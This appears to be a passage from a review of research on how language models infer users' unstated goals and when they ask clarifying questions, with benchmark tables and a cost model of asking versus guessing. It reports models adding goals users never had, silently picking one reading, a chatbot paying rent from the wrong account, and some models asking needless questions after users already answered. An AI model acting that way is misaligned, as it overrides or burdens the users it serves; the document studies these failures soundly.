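People handle doubt about what someone wants partly by making their guesses less specific. In experiments from the 1970s that Blaylock describes, people read about someone's actions and explained what he was trying to do. They usually gave a single explanation even when several were possible. If details were missing, they kept it vague ("John is getting something to eat"), and they revised it when new actions did not fit. Most later programs instead kept a long list of specific plans and eliminated them one by one. A vague guess may be enough to choose a reply, since a list of nearby places to eat would suit John whatever he wanted to eat.

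### How well language models infer hidden goals

Language models learn about trains, file permissions and snakes from their training text, so developers no longer need to write out every plan by hand. But the models do not always apply this knowledge to what the user wants to achieve. For example, they had trouble with the mistaken requests in *XYBench*.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models could work out users' unstated goals. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the user's current account, which causes overdraft fees. They define a stated goal as misaligned with the user's true goal if some series of actions would achieve the first but not the second. Here, paying immediately from the current account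 achieves the stated goal of paying the rent, but not the true goal of paying it later by credit card.

The tests used 500 standard planning puzzles in five settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each puzzle had a goal made up of two to six conditions, some of which the researchers hid from the model. They also gave the imaginary user false beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to name the complete goal using the remaining conditions, the true starting situation, the user's beliefs about it, and the main clue, which was the plan the user expected the model to follow.

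None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about their habits, because the instructions told them to name the goal and no user was there to reply. In another round, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another model that knew the goal answered them. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each model named the complete goal and nothing else. The final request had the same wording in both rounds.

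| Setting | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, after questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped both models with the blocks but made Qwen worse in the other four settings. Gemma's average across all five settings rose from 18% to 24%, while Qwen's fell from 29% to 24%. Some runs did not finish, so the two rounds don't cover exactly the same puzzles.

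One reason for the poor results is that the models added goals the user did not have. Gemma did this in 17% of its answers without questions and 33% after questions, while Qwen went from 11% to 36%. The model playing the user may have contributed, because it sometimes gave false information. In one case it stated that the list of goals in the problem file was complete, although the researchers had removed some. At other times it listed the hidden goals, which left the questioner little to infer.

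These results show that a user's answer does not automatically fix a wrong guess, but they are poor evidence of how often chatbots misread people. The models were medium-sized, the puzzles were artificial, and the researchers chose the hidden conditions at random. Real unstated goals usually follow from common sense, as when someone who asks for a train time also wants to catch the train, which may make them easier for models to infer.

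### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models should treat unstated goals. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to make strong assumptions about what the user wants. It lets them presume some long-term goals, including learning and seeking the truth, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This favours gently correcting a false premise in a question over giving an answer that leaves it uncorrected.

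Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates the user's immediate request from the final goal behind it and from standards the user would expect but doesn't mention. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also warns against reading a request too literally or too liberally.

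The two documents mostly agree. Anthropic's describes in more detail what a user may want beyond the literal request, while OpenAI's is more specific about which goals a model should assume. Neither specifies how confident a model must be before acting on its guess, so the model has to judge that itself. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and don't show how the models actually behave.

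### Objections to inferring purposes

One objection is that a system may override what the user asked for. A user who wants only the departure time may be irritated by a long explanation of train travel, and a banking chatbot that adds a goal of its own could make an unwanted payment. This concern is serious because the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's tests often added goals.

The risk is much smaller if the system answers the question as asked and offers anything else as an addition. Adding a gate number the passenger didn't want does almost no harm. The system needs more confidence to act on a guess. Under the scoring rule from the first section, if an unwanted payment does 20 times as much harm as a correctly guessed one does good, the system should make the payment only when it is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure.

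Inference can also stereotype people. A system might learn that few people of a certain age or sex keep snakes, and use a lower prior for anyone who seems to belong to that group. With a prior of 3%, it would return programming pages for "python eggs". Even if the prior is accurate for the group as a whole, the snake keepers in it would get the wrong result every time.

Group averages matter less when the user's own words are specific, and a few more words can outweigh a profile. Suppose a snake keeper has a 10% chance of typing "python eggs incubation temperature" and a programmer has a 0.01% chance. Even with the 3% prior, the probability that the user is a snake keeper is then 97%. When the words are ambiguous, a reply that covers both meanings treats users the same whatever group they belong to. However, a language model can still pick up group averages from its training text and apply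 them without being told to.

Another objection is that inferring a user's purpose well requires intrusive data. Past searches, location and purchases can help reveal a purpose, and some of the most useful early help systems worked by monitoring what people did. WIZARD, a 1983 program that Blaylock describes, had to monitor users' commands because it offered help they had not asked for. When a user copied a file and then deleted the original, it suggested the rename command instead.

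Blaylock distinguishes two kinds of plan recognition. In intended recognition, people want the listener to understand their plan and choose their words accordingly, as the passenger at the station did. In keyhole recognition, the system infers a plan from behaviour that people may not know it is observing. A question-answering system can learn much of what users want through intended recognition, because they ask questions in order to be understood. This suggests that searching a user's history is harder to justify when the user could settle the doubt in a few words.

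## When to ask a clarifying question, and how well systems do it

A clarifying question can settle in a few words what a system would otherwise have to guess, but it delays the answer and gives the user more to do. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, discuss the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This Indian investment fund comes in two versions that hold the same investments. Investors buy the Direct version themselves and the Regular version through a distributor, whose commission adds to the fees. Over the three years to September 2026, Direct returned 14.72% a year and Regular 13.97%. A system that does not know which version the user owns has four options:

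- give the figure for the likelier version and leave out the other
- give both figures, labelled
- give one figure and state the assumption behind it
- ask which version the user owns

### When asking pays

Suppose a question has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a system gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Answering the likelier reading scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the system first asks which reading the user meant, it loses k points for the inconvenience to the user. It then scores 1 − k in total, provided the reply makes the meaning clear and the system answers correctly. The system should therefore ask if k is below 0.8. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, answering at once scores 0.9 on average, so the system should ask only if k is below 0.1.

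More generally, let q be the probability of the likeliest reading and c the penalty for a wrong answer. Asking beats guessing when 1 − k > q − c(1 − q), which rearranges to

k < (1 + c)(1 − q).

With c = 4, the limits for the two cases rise to 2 and 0.25. (If k is above 1, asking is worth less than nothing, and the system would do better to abstain.)

Asking may also fail because the user cannot answer or the system misuses the reply. If asking settles the meaning only with probability u, and the system otherwise uses its original guess, the limit becomes u(1 + c)(1 − q). With c = 1 and u = 0.5, the limit for the first case drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

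The next table compares all four options with c = 1. The assumed penalties are 0.2 points for asking the user a question, 0.1 for making the user read a second answer, and 0.2 for making the user correct a wrong assumption.

| Reply | Readings at 0.6 and 0.4 | Readings at 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the likelier reading | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Answer both readings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| State the assumption, and every user it does not fit notices | 0.92 | 0.99 |
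| State the assumption, and half of those users notice | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Ask first | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Stating an assumption can be better than asking because it inconveniences only the users who meant something else. In the first case, though, it is better only if at least five out of six of those users notice the assumption. Stating an assumption is also a poor choice when a wrong guess does damage before the user can object, as with the rent payment from the wrong account. Answering every reading works well for two readings but not for ten. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that each option's drawbacks also depend on the setting. A list of readings is awkward in a spoken reply or on a small screen, while someone at a desk may prefer it to another exchange.

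### Early datasets

The Qulac dataset, released in 2019, tests whether a clarifying question helps a web search system find the aspect of a topic that the user has in mind. ClariQ followed in 2020, with queries, clarifying questions and replies from crowd workers. Each of its conversations contains only one clarifying exchange.

AmbigQA, also from 2020, lists the possible readings of real web searches, with an answer for each. It found that more than half of the searches had several plausible answers. For example, a search for how many national basketball championships Louisville has could refer to the men's team or the women's. However, Berant and colleagues found that some of the listed readings were implausible, and kept only the questions on which a language model agreed with the human label.

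### How often models ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. In one test, the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they simply received the question, with or without retrieved passages, and a separate model checked whether their replies asked for clarification. The table gives results for four of the models.

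| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, no passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and retrieved passages usually lowered the rate further, much as they lowered abstention in earlier experiments. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not show it. The second column of figures weakens the claim that models recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o judged most of the clear questions ambiguous too, so its judgement would be a poor guide to when to ask. Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more often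 on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. The claim that models do not show it is much better supported, although their task was to answer questions, which may have discouraged asking. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some newer models handle ambiguity much better, at least when they have the data for both readings. Yadav and colleagues asked 11 models in use in late 2026 to calculate returns on a fund that came in two versions. The questions left out which version the investor owned or whether the investor had paid in one lump sum or monthly. The models had past unit prices for both versions, in a table or through tools. Of the 713 replies that gave a figure and could be classified reliably, 149 (21%) chose one reading without saying so, and five models produced 140 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always named the missing detail, but these two models also classified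 the replies.

When models list both readings, the order can still favour one of them. In 130 of 145 replies that gave both figures, the model started with the figure for the version in the first column of the data. Swapping the columns changed which version came first in 61 of 84 pairs. A user who reads only the first figure would get an answer that depends on the column order.

Models did worse when they saw only one figure. In another of Yadav and colleagues' tests, someone asks for the net inflow into a category of funds, and a lookup tool returns a number labelled only "growth". The number is the change in the funds' total assets, which also rises with the market and was 2.9 times the true inflow. Seven of eight models, most of them older or small, gave wrong answers to 69–90% of such questions. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 30%, and in most other cases pointed out the problem or asked a clarifying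 question. When a single result looks relevant, the user doesn't see the other readings and can't tell that one was chosen.

An instruction can make a model ask more often, but the model may then ask too often. Yadav and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to check what the question asked for against what each field measured. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but clarifying questions rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data were clearly labelled and no question was needed, the model still asked 21 times out of 53. They calculated that a needless question must be between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer for the instruction to work better than both leaving the model alone and having it always ask.

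### Research agents and stated assumptions

A wrong guess wastes more time when the system spends many minutes on its answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three deep research agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. These agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers took detailed research questions and removed details such as the time period or the population, or replaced technical terms with vague ones. They then scored each report on whether it covered what the original question asked for.

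Coverage fell in most cases, and removing a single detail was often enough to lower it. The citations still supported the claims as well as before, so checking them would not show a user that the report answered a different question.

The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four kinds of altered question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions, because agents probably do it on the questions that are hardest to interpret, and the scores don't measure the benefit of warning the user. But the user sees the warning only after the agent has done all the work, so correcting a wrong assumption takes a lot of extra work, which makes asking first more attractive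 for this kind of system.

### Choosing the question and using the reply

*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether models can pick the question that would supply the missing information in a reasoning problem. The models did well on school mathematics problems but poorly on the other types.

| Model | Mathematics word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
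| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |

If a model chooses the wrong question, it wastes the user's time and gets no useful information, so u is close to zero and asking is not worthwhile, however quickly the user can answer. These models are from 2024, and later ones may choose better questions.

Even a well-chosen clarifying question may not lead to a right answer. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company accounts, each with at least two defensible answers. One is about Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its group of apps. The agent could search the accounts and ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, who had a particular interpretation in mind. The table shows how often agents gave the answer for that interpretation.

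| Model | Free to ask | Made to ask four times | Told the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.9% | – | 91.9% |

The last column shows that the agents could find the figures once they knew what the user meant. Their clarifying questions usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly fail at turning the user's reply into the right answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports a similar problem. In its tests on 423 conversations, using an internal classifier to decide when a model should ask worked almost as well as telling the system exactly which turns needed a question. But the classifier did not reliably improve on letting the model reply as usual, because models often failed to use what they learned.

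The design of *FinInteract* makes agents score lower than they would in everyday use. The researchers dropped any question whose intended reading a model guessed in at least two of ten attempts, so agents had little chance of being right without asking. The typical question also had four readings, and separating four equally likely readings takes two yes-or-no questions. An agent that could ask an open question such as "Which figure do you mean?" might do much better.

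The agent in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) could ask open questions, and it succeeded far more often. The agent receives a vague request about a supply chain, such as "What is the forecast?" A second model plays the user and knows the exact request, including the date and perhaps a product and a site. A third grades the conversation. The agent worked out the exact request in 87% of 200 conversations, after an average of 4.8 turns. Some failures occurred because it stopped asking too early. For example, when the simulated user wanted June 2025 but said "the upcoming summer month", the agent sometimes accepted that as a date.

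Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the user, the questioner and the grader, so the user's replies may have been phrased in ways that were easy for the questioner to understand, and the grader may have missed the same problems the questioner missed. Only one author checked the grader, on one measure and 50 conversations.

### Knowing when to stop

Real users do not always give helpful replies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user, giving 6,120 short conversations. Ten models had to decide at each turn whether to ask a clarifying question or answer. The right decision was to answer after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and to ask again after any other kind of reply. The table shows how often three of the models decided correctly.

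| User's reply | Right decision | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 37% | 69% | 97% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 36% | 41% | 73% |
| Vague | Ask | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| Off topic | Ask | 96% | 89% | 60% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 92% | 82% | 42% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 94% | 70% | 39% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too few clarifying questions. Qwen did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked too many, and kept questioning nearly two-thirds of the users who had already given a precise reply or declined to give one. The evidence for the conclusion is stronger in longer conversations, where GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78% on the first turn to 56% on the third, and Qwen's fell from 87% to 21%, mainly because both models answered too soon.

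However, an answer on the third turn may not be too soon. The benchmark counts asking another question as correct even if the user's earlier replies have been useless, but a real user might lose patience. It would often be more helpful to give a provisional answer and state the assumption behind it, but the benchmark can't reward this because it has only two options.

Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which tracks the missing details and guesses the kind of user before it decides whether to ask a question. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88%. The agent chooses from the same six kinds of user that the researchers used to build the test, so the gain would probably be smaller with real people.

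### Training models to ask

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask clarifying questions. If people or programs rate only the next reply, they can rate a question below an answer because it seems to delay help. In the method from *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), a simulated user responds to the model's question, the model then answers, and the question's rating depends on that answer. Models trained this way did better than models trained on ratings of single replies, and they could also learn when a question was unnecessary.

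Berant and colleagues train a model to adjust to different costs. Its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model receives α and β as part of its instructions. Suppose that resolving an ambiguity would raise its expected accuracy by 30 points, and that it could do so by asking one question or by adding 20 words to cover both readings. With α = 10 and β = 1, asking costs 10 points and the longer answer costs 20, so the model should ask. With α = 40 it should give the longer answer, and if β is also 2, it should guess.

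Rewarding individual conversations would sometimes reinforce a poor strategy, because a guess can happen to match what the simulated user wanted. Berant and colleagues therefore run many conversations for each question, find the strategy with the best average reward across all the readings, and train only on conversations that follow it. Models trained this way adapted to the stated costs, including values they had not seen before, while models that only received instructions did not, even when told to reason about the costs first.

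Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking well. A model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one. The reward for asking well depends on how much the user's reply helps:

log P(right answer with the reply) − log P(right answer without it)

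A fixed copy of the model supplies these probabilities. If a reply doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. In one test, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table had figures for two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant, then answered correctly.

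Both rewards were necessary for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The last column shows how closely the model's answers matched the reference, from 0 to 1.

| Rewards in addition to answer quality | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Only for deciding to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Only for asking well | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
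| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |

The model with both rewards asks selectively, but it would still often annoy people. Only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so at these rates about three in five of its clarifying questions would be needless. On two general-knowledge question sets it had not seen in training, it asked only 6% and 9% of the time.

Li and colleagues need labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates such labels automatically from disagreement among models. Five different models answer each request, and a semantic entropy of at least 0.45 across their answers counts as a sign that the request needs clarification. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one differing answer is enough. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks information, and a further model decides when the two signals conflict.

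The system also uses disagreement among the models to choose which question to ask. It drafts three candidates, simulates a reply to each, and has the five models answer again using that reply. Suppose the answers first split two, two and one (entropy 1.05), and a reply about budget brings four of the five into agreement (entropy 0.50). The budget question then has a gain of 0.55, the drop in entropy. The system keeps the candidate with the largest gain and uses it to train one smaller model, which then works without the others.

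On the CLAMBER test set, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model correctly decided whether to ask 65% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. An earlier method reached 64% but needed about 120,000 training examples instead of 10,000. For a yes-or-no decision, 65% is still low. One likely reason is that models also disagree about questions that are clear but hard, and asking the user cannot supply knowledge the models lack.

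### What people accept

Whether a system asks too often depends on k, and few of these studies give evidence of its size. Berant and colleagues take the costs as given and leave inferring them from users' preferences to later work. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that needless questions interrupt a conversation and make it less pleasant. MIMICS, a large dataset, records how people engaged with clarifying questions in web search, but engagement is an imperfect measure because someone may click on a suggested option without getting a better result.

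Yang and colleagues had three experts and a group of ordinary users compare their model's replies with those of other systems, using 100 examples for each comparison. The model won more often than it lost against most of the others, but many comparisons with the strongest systems ended in a tie. The raters were judging replies to someone else's request, so they did not have to answer the clarifying questions or wait for a result. Their ratings therefore probably understate the burden of being asked.

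In a small study in *FinInteract*, annotators who saw only a question and the relevant passage chose the default reading 66% of the time. If users wanted the default reading equally often, q would be 0.66, and with c = 1 a system should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 0.68 points. That would favour asking in most cases, but only for questions selected for their ambiguity.

### Users who always know what they want

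Researchers trained or tested nearly all of these systems with a language model in place of the user. The model usually has access to the exact meaning of the request and provides it when asked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes such a user. In the calculation above, this amounts to setting u close to 1 on the user's side, which makes asking look more valuable than it is. If only half of real users could answer a question, a system trained this way would accept up to twice as much inconvenience from asking as it should.

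There are good reasons to expect a lower u. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out 203 in which the researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the new version contained information missing from the first. This was often the scope of the question (45%) or a technical term or specific name (37%). Someone who didn't know the right term couldn't have supplied it in reply to a clarifying question, and may have learned it from the first answer, so a provisional answer can be more useful to them than a question.

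Simulated users can also be unhelpful in ways that people are not, like the one in the planning puzzles that wrongly said its list of goals was complete. The difficult users in *ClarifyMT-Bench* are a better test than perfectly cooperative ones, but the researchers defined the six kinds of behaviour themselves and did not measure how common each is among real people.

A system can raise u by asking about something the user is likely to know. An investor may not know whether their fund is the Direct or the Regular version, but will probably remember whether they bought it through a distributor. Sometimes the system can find the fact itself instead of asking. When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a tool that could look up the investor's records, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash fetched the missing fact without being told to and answered correctly in all 20 runs.
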